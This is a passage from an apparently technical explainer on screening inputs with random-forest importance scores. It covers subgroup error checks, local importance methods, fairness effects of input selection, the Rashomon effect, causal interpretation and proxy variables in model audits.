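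More data makes a rare effect easier to confirm but doesn't raise its share of the variation. In a table of a million patients, about 1,000 would have condition G, and no useless column would match their outcomes by chance. Z would still explain only 0.4% of the variation, so a fixed cut-off of 0.005 would still remove it. Comparing permutation scores with the scores of shadow inputs is a better rule for a table this large, because chance scores shrink as the number of cases grows. Even this rule can keep Z only if the trees have isolated the group.

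## Checking the discarded inputs group by group

Once a hospital stops ordering a test, nobody collects the results that could show it was a mistake to drop it. Before giving up an input for good, the analyst should compare the later model's errors with and without the discarded inputs, separately for each group of cases that matters:

1. List the groups before looking at any results, and decide which type of error matters and how large a rise is acceptable. Keep the columns that define the groups in the test data, even if the model won't use them.
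2. Train the later model on the same cases with all the inputs and again with the shortlist, putting equal effort into tuning. Repeat this with several seeds, because two networks can differ by chance even when their inputs are the same.
3. Count the errors of both versions in each group, using cases that played no part in the screen or the training.
4. If the errors in a group rise too much, restore the discarded inputs that the group needs.
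5. Retrain the model and check every group again, on cases that did not influence the decision to restore.

The type of error matters because it can change even when a group's accuracy barely does. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models with and without race as an input. Adding race left overall accuracy at 76.75% and slightly raised accuracy for Black patients, from 78.6% to 78.8%. But the share of admitted patients whom the model identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients. Accuracy held steady because fewer false alarms offset the missed admissions. The harm here came from adding an input, which is why step 5 covers every group and not only the one that needed help.

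### Judging a change against sampling error

Suppose discarding some inputs raises errors among 10,000 test cases from 1,000 to 1,040. In one group of 200 cases, errors rise from 20 to 60, so this group accounts for the whole increase.

Both versions of the model predict the same cases, so the analyst should count the cases that only one version gets wrong. Write b for the number that become wrong after the cut, c for the number that become right, and n for the number of cases. The error rate changes by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

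√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table uses plausible values of b and c. The last column adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors.

| | Cases | Error before | Error after | Newly wrong | Newly right | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 240 | 200 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| The group | 200 | 10% | 30% | 45 | 5 | 13.6 to 26.4 |
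| Everyone else | 9,800 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 195 | 195 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

The overall rise could easily be due to chance, so an analyst who looked only at the first row would probably accept the cut. But chance can't explain the rise in the group. If the cut made no difference there, each of the 50 changed cases would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 5 would be about four in a billion.

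Results are rarely this clear in small groups. In a group of 20, the same percentages mean a rise from two errors to six. Even if four cases became wrong and none became right, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Finding no significant rise in a small group is therefore no evidence that the cut is safe. A better test is whether the upper end of the interval is within the acceptable rise from step 1. If the limit is 5 points, the group of 200 fails and everyone else passes. A group of 20 can hardly pass, so the analyst has to find more cases or keep the inputs.

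Testing many groups produces false alarms. Two sexes, five age bands and four regions make 40 groups, and if the cut is harmless, testing each at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm about 87% of the time. Dividing the 5% by 40 solves this but makes real harm harder to detect. A false alarm usually only means keeping an unnecessary column, so a reasonable compromise is to test at the 5% level first and then confirm each alarm on new cases.

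The comparison can't reveal an effect that neither version of the model has learned. If a group's error rate is 30% with and without the discarded inputs, while everyone else's is 10%, discarding them did no harm, but the model may still fail to use an input that matters for that group.

### Finding the inputs to restore

A screen may have discarded hundreds of columns, and permutation within the affected group can show which ones to restore:

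1. Take the model trained on all the inputs, and measure its error on the group's held-out cases.
2. Shuffle one discarded input among these cases only, and measure the error again. Repeat the shuffle and average the rises.
3. Put the column back and do the same for every other discarded input, shuffling strongly correlated inputs together as a block.
4. Restore the highest-scoring inputs first, retraining each time, until the group's error is within the limit.

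In the earlier hospital example, the drug input Z matters only for the one patient in a thousand who has a rare condition, so shuffling it among all patients hardly raises the error. Among patients with the condition, shuffling Z raises the squared error of a perfect model by 8 and shuffling X raises it by 2, so Z is four times as important for this group. Restoring Z alone would not help, though, because the model also needs the column that records the condition.

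*xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for importance scores, describes a general form of this method called relative feature importance. The method replaces an input's values with random draws that depend on other columns the analyst chooses. If the analyst chooses only group membership, this amounts to shuffling within groups. The analyst still has to report the rise in error for each group separately, since an average over all the groups would hide the effect again.

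When there is no list of groups, the analyst can create some with a small decision tree. The analyst trains the tree to predict the discarded input from the other inputs, shuffles the input within each leaf, and records the rise in error for each leaf. Cases in the same leaf tend to have similar values of the input, so shuffling creates few unrealistic combinations. But the tree groups cases by how the input varies, so it may not separate the cases where the input matters. If the drug is unrelated to everything else in the table, the tree finds no useful splits, and the patients with the rare condition stay mixed with everyone else.

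Another option is to repeat the whole selection within each group. *Development and validation of cluster-specific diagnostic models for osteoporosis* did this for two groups of people with chronic kidney disease, keeping the inputs that both the lasso and Boruta selected. This kept uric acid and creatinine in one group and red blood cell count in the other, but none of the three was kept when all patients were analyzed together. The study compares the general model's accuracy on all patients with each group-specific model's accuracy on its own group, so it doesn't show that using the general list lowered accuracy for either group.

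The gain from separate selection can be very small. In *Ethnic disparity in diagnosing asymptomatic bacterial vaginosis using machine learning*, selecting inputs separately by ethnicity raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for ill and healthy patients) from 0.925 to 0.931 for Black patients. It did not significantly improve balanced accuracy for white, Hispanic or Asian patients.

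### Local scores when the groups are unknown

If nobody knows which groups to check, the analyst can rank the inputs by their highest local scores as well as their averages. In the hospital example, Z ranks far below X by average SHAP value but is level with X by highest value.

A forest's impurity scores can also be broken down by case. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) introduced Local MDI, which follows a case down each tree and credits each input with the decrease in impurity at its splits. In the earlier tree with inputs A and B, the split on B divides a group with a Gini index of 0.375 into groups with 0.18 and 0.495. B therefore scores 0.195 for the 40 cases in the purer group, −0.12 for the 20 in the more mixed group, and zero for the 40 cases that do not reach the split. The average over all 100 cases is 0.054, which is B's global score.

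Local MDI has the same biases as the global score, since it uses the same splits and training cases. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, adapted the MDI+ score to single cases to reduce these biases. For each tree, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the regression that MDI+ uses, with a column for every split, the original inputs and a penalty on large weights. Include the out-of-bag cases as well as the training cases, and use logistic regression for a two-class outcome.
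2. For the case of interest, multiply each column's value by its weight, and add up the products for all the columns that belong to the same input. An input that the tree never splits on scores zero.
3. Average each input's scores over all the trees, and rank the inputs by the size of the result, ignoring the sign.

Without the penalty and the original values, each product is the change in the tree's prediction at that split. For a case with "yes" for A and "no" for B, the predicted share of positives rises from 0.50 to 0.75 at the first split and falls to 0.45 at the second. A scores +0.25 and B scores −0.30, so B matters more than A for this case, even though B's global impurity score is less than a third of A's.

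Liang and colleagues tested Local MDI+ on 12 data sets. For each training case, they kept the top 10% of the inputs by local score, replaced the others with their averages, and trained a new forest. Local MDI+ had the best average rank of the four methods compared, at 1.25, against 2.17 for LIME (which fits a simple model around each case), 2.83 for SHAP values and 3.75 for Local MDI. Its rankings of the inputs also changed least between random seeds. The researchers did not test specifically for inputs that matter in only a few cases, so the results are indirect evidence that Local MDI+ would find them.

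With fully grown trees and 81 inputs, scoring took about 0.15 seconds per case on 16 processor cores, or 25 minutes for 10,000 cases. SHAP values took about 0.09 seconds per case.

An input's single highest score is a poor basis for judging it, because useless inputs also score high in some cases by chance. The average of its ten highest scores on held-out cases is steadier, and computing the same average for shuffled copies of the inputs shows how high it can get without any real effect. Averaging over too many cases hides effects that occur in only a few. If ten cases in 10,000 score 1 and the rest score close to 0, the average of the top 1% is only about 0.1.

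Local scores can also reveal the groups. Liang and colleagues clustered houses in Miami by their Local MDI+ scores and fitted a separate linear regression for price in each cluster. The error was up to 40% lower than with one regression for all the houses. Clusters based on other local scores gave higher errors. That comparison is more informative, because separate regressions always fit their own cases at least as well as a single one.

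Like SHAP values, these scores miss any effect that the forest hasn't learned. Training the later network on all the inputs and computing local scores from it may reveal inputs whose effects the forest missed.

### A small tree for the cases that got worse

A more direct way to find unknown groups starts from the errors:

1. Divide the held-out cases into two halves.
2. In the first half, give each case a 1 if it became wrong after the cut, a −1 if it became right and a 0 if nothing changed. For a numerical outcome, use the change in squared error.
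3. Train a tree with two or three levels and at least 50 cases per leaf to predict this number from all the original inputs, including the discarded ones.
4. Find the leaves with the highest averages, and write down the questions that lead to them.
5. Apply the same questions to the second half, and test whether the errors rise there too.

In the worked example, the average is 0.004 for all cases and 0.20 for the affected group. If two questions can describe that group, such as whether a patient is over 80 and whether they have kidney disease, the tree has a good chance of finding it. The second half of the data is essential because the tree searches many possible groups and will often find one that looks harmed only by chance. The tree also can't isolate a group smaller than the minimum leaf size, so a group of ten patients can't form its own leaf.

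*Mining the Minoria* (2024) presents a way to search for groups that are hard to describe with a few yes-or-no questions. The search looks for weighted combinations of inputs, such as height and salary, in which most cases lie close together, a few lie far out, and the model predicts those few poorly. An expert then judges whether those few cases form a meaningful group. In the paper's example, the outlying cases are mostly female athletes.

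### Selecting inputs case by case

Some methods choose different inputs for each case instead of one list for everyone. A well-known example is INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2018. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), it trains three models:

1. A baseline model predicts the outcome from all the inputs.
2. A selector reads all of a case's inputs and gives each one a probability of being kept. A random draw with these probabilities decides which inputs to keep.
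3. A predictor sees only the kept inputs and predicts the outcome.

The selector learns to make two things small at once, which *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) writes as

(difference between the predictions from all inputs and from the kept inputs) + λ · (number of inputs kept)

The number λ is the penalty for keeping one input for one case. Applying the penalty per case makes a large difference when an effect is rare. In the hospital example, if the method keeps Z only for patients with the condition, both the benefit and the penalty apply to one case per thousand. A global list gives the same small benefit, but the penalty applies to every patient. The selector can still learn when Z matters only if the data include enough patients with the condition.

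INVASE doesn't reduce the number of inputs that have to be measured, because the selector uses all of them to make its choice. That choice can also reveal the answer to the predictor. If the selector keeps a column only for patients it classifies as ill, the predictor can learn to predict illness from that column's presence, whatever its value. For someone who needs one fixed list, case-by-case selection is most useful as a check on the discarded inputs. If the selector often keeps one of them for a particular kind of case, that input is worth testing in the group comparison.

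### What selection has done to minority groups

Few studies have measured how input selection affects different groups, and most of those did not use a random-forest ranking. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, ran one of the most relevant tests. They chose six inputs for all groups to share, then trained separate boosted trees for each group. The largest task was to predict the number of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 43 American states, each treated as a group, from 2,110 inputs that measured how often people had searched for various symptoms over the previous week.

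The table compares two ways of choosing the inputs, XGBoost importance on the pooled data and PopFS, which takes the groups into account. The gain is the fall in error compared with always predicting the same value, so the rows are not comparable.

| Outcome and groups | Pooled XGBoost, average gain | Pooled XGBoost, worst group | PopFS, average gain | PopFS, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 admissions, 43 states | 0.617 | 0.000 | 0.731 | 0.333 |
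| Blood lead in children, 3 age bands | 0.224 | 0.187 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Income, 10 states | 0.681 | 0.525 | 0.689 | 0.530 |
| High or low income, men and women | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.043 |

In the COVID-19 task, the six inputs chosen from the pooled ranking worked well on average but were useless in at least one state. The difference was much smaller in most of the other tasks. The study compares sets of six inputs with each other, not with all 2,110, so it doesn't show how much each state lost from cutting the inputs to six.

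PopFS tries swapping inputs in and out of the list and scores each list by combining the groups' gains. With equal weights, its standard setting uses the geometric mean, which a low gain pulls down more than it does the ordinary average. For example, if one list gives two groups gains of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the first has the higher average (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.45 against 0.30).

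Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection*, show how pooling can hide an input that matters to most cases. In one simulation, an input has a weight of 8 in a group with 40% of the cases and −8 in another with 35%. Its average weight overall is only 0.4 × 8 − 0.35 × 8 = 0.4, while an input with a weight of 10 in the remaining 25% averages 2.5. The lasso, trained on the pooled data, therefore worked best for the smallest group and poorly for the two larger ones. XGBoost showed a similar pattern, and the results were similar whether the later model was a forest or a neural network.

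Swaroop and colleagues' method did far better than pooled selection on census data from three states. But they had first used a random forest on the pooled data to cut the table to 18 inputs, so they may have dropped inputs that were useful in only one state. In Lyu and colleagues' test on ten states, the same method did worse than pooled XGBoost, with an average gain of 0.092 against 0.681.

Studies give mixed results on whether using fewer inputs makes a model less fair. *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (2021) found that adding inputs improved fairness by 38% on average. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) found that simple scoring systems with fewer than 20 non-zero weights systematically disadvantaged women when predicting high salaries. In contrast, *Age-Stratified Analysis of COVID-19 Outcome Using Machine Learning Predictive Models* reported that cutting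 a model to 12 inputs improved its performance in every age group.

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three standard methods of selecting inputs to six data sets with 4 to 17 inputs. They measured the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of positive cases that the model identified. Selection changed this gap by between −0.02 and 0.05. They then simulated similar data sets with slightly different relationships between the inputs. Among the simulations based on American census data, keeping only the top inputs widened the gap by 0.23 in one and narrowed it by 0.08 in another. Discarding inputs may therefore do harm in one data set even if it was harmless in a similar one.

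In *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) argue that dropping rare inputs is likely to affect minority groups most. Their method keeps only the characteristics that enough people report as relevant to their own case, so those that matter mainly to a small group are the most likely to be dropped. They add that dropping rare characteristics can improve accuracy, up to a point.

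### Keeping an input whatever its rank

Some groups are too small for any of these checks to be reliable. A test set of 10,000 patients, for example, contains only about ten with a condition that affects one person in a thousand. The analyst should then keep an input, whatever its rank, if there is good outside evidence that it has a large effect in such a group and if an error there would be worse than the burden of collecting the input. One example is whether a patient takes a drug that is dangerous to people with a rare disease. The analyst should also keep the column that identifies the group.

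Experts should name these inputs and give their reasons before they see the ranking, or the list may grow to include whatever inputs each of them favours. An input already in the records that costs nothing to collect needs less justification than an expensive test.

Keeping the columns doesn't guarantee that the later model will use them. A network trained on ten patients with the condition may learn nothing about the drug's effect, or learn the wrong thing. A fixed rule that refers such patients to a doctor is safer than relying on the model's prediction.

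## What a ranking says about the later model and about the world

A bar chart of importance scores describes only the forest it came from, but readers often take it to show which inputs the later network uses, which carry information about the outcome, and which cause the outcome. Doctors, for example, know that a drug is dangerous to certain patients from trials and case reports, not from a forest ranking.

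The inputs a forest ranks highly, the inputs a later model relies on, and the causes of the outcome can all differ. Suppose a table for predicting storms contains air pressure readings from a wall barometer and from a nearby weather station. The forest may split mostly on the barometer, while a network trained on the same table relies mostly on the station. Both columns carry information because air pressure usually falls before a storm, but neither instrument causes the storm, and changing the barometer's reading by hand would not affect the weather.

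### Which score answers which question

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) work out what each score shows about the data. They distinguish inputs that are informative on their own from inputs that add information to all the others, and no single score can measure both properties. The barometer is informative on its own but adds almost nothing to the station's reading. In the earlier lamp example, each switch is useless on its own but becomes essential once you know the other's position.

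| Question | Suitable score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| How did the forest sort its training cases? | Impurity importance | None, but the answer covers only that forest |
| How much does a model's accuracy depend on the input? | Permutation importance of that same model | Held-out cases, and shuffling that creates few unrealistic ones |
| Is the input informative on its own? | Fall in error when a model uses only this input instead of predicting the average | The model is close to the best possible |
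| Does the input add information to all the others? | Conditional permutation, or drop and retrain | Realistic replacement values for permutation, near-optimal models for retraining |
| Would changing the input change the outcome? | None of these alone | An experiment or causal knowledge |

Ordinary permutation importance is a poor guide to the information in the data. Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero score means an input is informative on its own if, among cases with the same outcome, that input is unrelated to all the other inputs. Without this condition, a useless input can score high. In their example, the outcome is unrelated to X1, and X2 is an exact copy of X1. A model that predicts X1 − X2 always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction here. If the outcome and both inputs have variance 1, the model's squared error is 1. Shuffling X1 raises the error to 3, so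 X1 gets an importance of 2.

Something similar happened by accident in their simulation. A linear model that explained 99.7% of the variation contained the term 0.36 · X1 − 0.36 · X2, where X1 and X2 were nearly identical inputs unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance rated both as relevant.

A score of zero is even harder to interpret. Suppose two delivery firms both take three days on average, but one always takes exactly three and the other takes anywhere from one to five. A model judged by squared error predicts three days for both, so the choice of firm scores zero even though it affects how much delivery times vary. A zero shows that an input carries no information about the outcome only if the model is the best possible one and the error measure is cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gave to what happened. For permutation importance, even these conditions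 are not enough.

Ewald and colleagues also trained a forest with 12 inputs on 731 days of bicycle rentals, and it explained 90% of the variation on test days. Permutation and drop-and-retrain scores ranked the inputs differently. The researchers conclude from the retraining scores that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday each provide information that the other inputs don't. That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because a forest with default settings is unlikely to be the best possible model. The R package *xplainfi* makes such comparisons easier by computing ordinary permutation, conditional permutation and drop-and-retrain scores through one interface.

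### Why equally accurate models use different inputs

Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different but equally good models. Breiman named it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

Redundant inputs are one cause. If columns x and x′ are identical, the prediction

w · x + (1 − w) · x′

is the same for every value of w. All the permutation importance goes to x when w is 1 and to x′ when w is 0. Random starting weights or a penalty on large weights can decide between these models, although accuracy cannot.

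Models can also reach the same accuracy by being wrong about different cases. One model may use a blood test that identifies 50 ill patients, and another may use a scan that identifies 50 different ones. With few test cases, many more models have accuracies too close to tell apart.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measured how much importance can vary among good models. They define a model's reliance on an input as

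(error after shuffling the input) / (error before shuffling)

A reliance score of 1 means the model does not rely on the input, and 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the error. The method then searches for the lowest and highest scores among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's.

They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they trained models to reproduce its scores for violent reoffending, using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used a flexible kind of regression that compares each case with 500 training cases, and counted a model as good if its error was at most about 10% higher than the reference model's.

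| Inputs | Reliance of the reference model | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models | Error ratio after dropping the inputs and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 | 3.61 | 1.87 |

An analyst with only the reference model would report that race and sex hardly mattered, but another good model might rely on them so much that shuffling them raises its error by 56%. The order of the two groups of variables is more certain, because every good model relied more on age, prior offences and felony charge than any good model relied on race and sex. Sampling error still leaves some doubt, since the 95% intervals for the two ranges overlap slightly (1.00 to 1.73 for race and sex, 1.62 to 3.96 for the other variables).

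For screening, the highest value matters most. If it is close to 1, no good model of that type relies on the input, so the analyst can discard it with little loss of accuracy. This rule also keeps the analyst from discarding both of two identical columns, because each has a high highest value when some good model relies on that column alone. A low score from one forest doesn't show that no other good model relies on the input. But Fisher and colleagues left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem, and a low value for another type of model doesn't show that a network could not use the input.

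*Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) plots how much each good model relies on one input against how much it relies on another. If the points slope downwards, models that rely less on one input rely more on the other, so the two can probably replace each other.

### Same accuracy, different genes

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) shows how a routine setting can determine which genes a study reports. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 data divisions and 100 strengths of the penalty on large weights. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between models with strong and weak penalties. However, the gene HMGCS2 ranked among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions when the penalty was strong and in none when it was weak. The gene CCK ranked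 among the top 50 in 2 divisions with the strong penalty and 87 with the weak one.

Averaging over many models did not solve the problem. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who each averaged importance scores over a conventional range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. None of the lists included HMGCS2. In 43 of the 50 simulations, the list combined the genes favoured by strong and weak penalties more fully than any single model did, so it did not describe any model that had been trained or tested.

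Decision trees vary in a similar way. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the input ranking from the single best small tree with the ranking from 10,000 nearly optimal trees. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on the anneal data set and −0.22 on bank data. The ranking from the best 100 trees agreed more closely with the ranking from the 10,000, at 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64 respectively.

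Comparing different types of model widens the range further. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) found that importance can vary substantially between model types, and they question the common practice of interpreting data through only one type. *Ecological niche modeling for surveillance of foot-and-mouth disease in South Asia* also reports that models with similar performance depended on different inputs.

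Different models often agree on the strongest inputs. In *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife*, two kinds of logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees all ranked neuroticism first. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) compared a forest and a network that detected electrical faults with 99.7% and 99.0% accuracy. Both relied most on the currents in phases A and B, but importance was concentrated in a few inputs in the forest and spread more evenly in the network. Screening with a forest could therefore remove inputs that such a network would use, even though the two models agree on the strongest ones.

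### Measuring the network itself

To find out what the network uses, the analyst has to measure importance on the network after the screen:

1. Train the network on the shortlist with at least ten seeds and several reasonable settings, such as different penalties. Keep every version whose error on validation cases is within a margin chosen in advance.
2. For each of these networks, measure permutation importance on separate held-out cases, both for single inputs and for blocks of strongly correlated ones.
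3. Repeat this with conditional permutation, to see how far the scores depend on redundancy or unrealistic cases.
4. Report the lowest and highest score for each input. Rank one input above another only if it scores higher in every network, a rule in the spirit of *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), which looks for statements about importance that all good models support.
5. For an input that the analyst might still remove, drop it and retrain.

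The last step compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the input, as Fisher and colleagues point out. The networks in step 1 are also only a sample of the good ones, so the full range of scores is probably wider.

Ordinary and restricted shuffling sometimes rank the same inputs highest. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) used both on a network trained on housing data, and the property-tax rate and access to main roads scored highest with each method.

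SHAP values can add detail about single predictions, but they also need to be computed more than once. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that, for two types of network, the three highest-ranked inputs for a prediction often changed between runs even though the SHAP values hardly changed. Small differences between a forest's scores and a network's may also come from how an analyst measures the scores. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converted networks into trees that compute the same function, and several common scoring methods still gave the two versions slightly different scores. For similar reasons, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that different scores are not conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

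None of these measurements covers the discarded inputs, because the later network never received them. Finding out whether a network would have used them requires training one on the full table, as in the earlier search for inputs to restore.

### Prediction and cause

The barometer ranks high because falling air pressure affects both its needle and the weather. Medical data contain many such inputs. Ewald and colleagues note that symptoms can help predict a disease, but treating them does not affect the disease.

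The opposite mistake is to dismiss a cause because it ranks low. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and the table contains both the dose and the patient's blood pressure during treatment. Once the model has the blood pressure, the dose adds nothing to the prediction. A screen may therefore discard the dose, even though it is the input a doctor can change.

The simulation by Ewald and colleagues contains a cause of this kind. X4 is a slightly noisy copy of X3, and the outcome is

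X4 + X5 + X4 · X5 + noise

X3 therefore affects the outcome only through X4. These equations imply a correlation of about 0.57 between X3 and the outcome. Permutation importance did not detect this relationship, but training a model on X3 alone did.

Even X4, a direct cause, adds little once X3 is known. With the best possible models, dropping X4 and retraining would increase the squared error by only about 1% of the increase from dropping X5. The guide lists X5 as the only input that adds information beyond what all the others provide, which is nearly right, but X4 also adds a little.

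Leaving out the intermediate would restore the importance of the dose or of X3. But an analyst can't tell from the data alone which column is the cause and which is the intermediate. Telling them apart requires knowledge of how the outcome comes about, or an experiment.

An importance score can have a causal meaning under strict conditions. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for a treatment that patients either receive or do not. If chance decides who receives it and the model is the best possible one, the model's reliance on the treatment is

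1 + 2 · p · (1 − p) · (a² + v) / σ²

where p is the share of patients treated, a is the average effect, v is how much the effect varies between kinds of patient that the other inputs can distinguish, and σ² is the variance of the remaining noise.

Even in an ideal experiment, the reliance does not measure the size of the average treatment effect. Suppose the treatment raises the outcome by 2 for everyone and σ² is 1. The reliance is 3 if half the patients receive the treatment but about 1.08 if only 1% do, although the treatment works equally well in both cases. If the treatment instead raises the outcome by 2 for half of the patients and lowers it by 2 for the rest, the average effect is zero, but the reliance is still 3 when half receive it.

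Without random assignment, treated and untreated patients with the same values in the other columns must be comparable in every other respect, and each group of patients with the same values must include both treated and untreated patients. An unmeasured cause can break the first condition, for example if doctors give the drug to patients who look frail but the table doesn't record frailty. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) addresses this problem together with the variation among good models.

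Most screening studies meet none of these conditions, so they should make modest claims. *Baseline predictors of response to a group-based speech and communication intervention*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, sets a good example by treating its importance rankings as descriptive, not as evidence of independent causal contributions.

### What discarding an input does to an audit

Removing a sensitive input such as race from the table stops the network from using that column directly, but the network may recover the same information from other columns. Suppose three columns, such as neighbourhood, school and first language, each point to the right one of two groups 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right in

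0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. With five such columns, the figure is about 94%.

A forest screen can create this situation by accident. If the other columns mask race, race gets a low score and drops off the shortlist, while the columns that stand in for it remain. It would then be wrong to tell an auditor that the model ignores race.

COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but Fisher and colleagues describe the concern that it may use it indirectly, through proxies. Some proxies are also reasonable predictors. For example, the number of prior convictions helps predict the risk of reoffending, but it also reflects unequal arrest rates, especially for minor and drug-related offences.

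An auditor therefore needs the sensitive column even if the network does not:

1. Keep the column in a separate file that the auditor can match to the test cases.
2. Train a model to predict the sensitive input from the shortlist. If it does much better than guessing, the network could recover the input too.
3. Compare the network's predictions and errors between groups, first overall and then among people who are similar in the inputs that everyone accepts as legitimate.
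4. Shuffle the suspected proxies as a block, and record how much each person's prediction changes as well as the rise in average error.

Step 2 shows only what the network could do. Step 3 can reveal a difference in treatment, but Fisher and colleagues warn that the comparison becomes superficial if the list of legitimate inputs is too long, because it may then include proxies. Step 4 shows that the network uses those columns, but not whether it uses them for what they reveal about race. If race were kept in the model, a low permutation score for it would not rule this out, since the proxies could still carry most of its influence.

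### Cheap hypotheses or an interpretable model

A forest ranking is still worth computing. It takes little time, requires no theory of the outcome, and can suggest where to look first. A biologist who can test only 20 of 5,000 genes in the laboratory can use the ranking to choose them, and the experiments will expose the false leads. An unexpected input at the top can also reveal an error in the data, as the blank identifiers did in the competition to predict research grants. Mistakes in the ranking do less harm in these uses because someone checks each result by other means.

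Critics of opaque models, including Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind the COMPAS analysis, argue that analysts should use an interpretable model throughout where they can, such as a short decision tree or a scoring sheet that adds a few points for each answer. The Rashomon effect supports this argument, because if many different models predict almost equally well, some of them may be simple. *CASHomon Sets* cites earlier work in which sets of near-equal models often included interpretable ones that performed about as well as the best. With such a model, anyone can see which inputs determine a prediction, and an auditor can see at once which possible proxies it contains.

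Even an interpretable model doesn't show which inputs matter in the world. Bensmail's models were logistic regressions, which give each gene a single visible weight, yet equally accurate models relied on different genes. A simple model trained on a forest's shortlist also can't use any input the screen removed. For some tasks, there may be no simple model that is accurate enough.

The analyst can settle the last point by setting an acceptable loss of accuracy, then testing the simple model and the network on the same outer folds. If the simple model is within that limit, it is the better choice for decisions that people may need to question. Otherwise, the analyst has to decide whether the network's extra accuracy justifies the additional work of measuring which inputs it uses and auditing its predictions.
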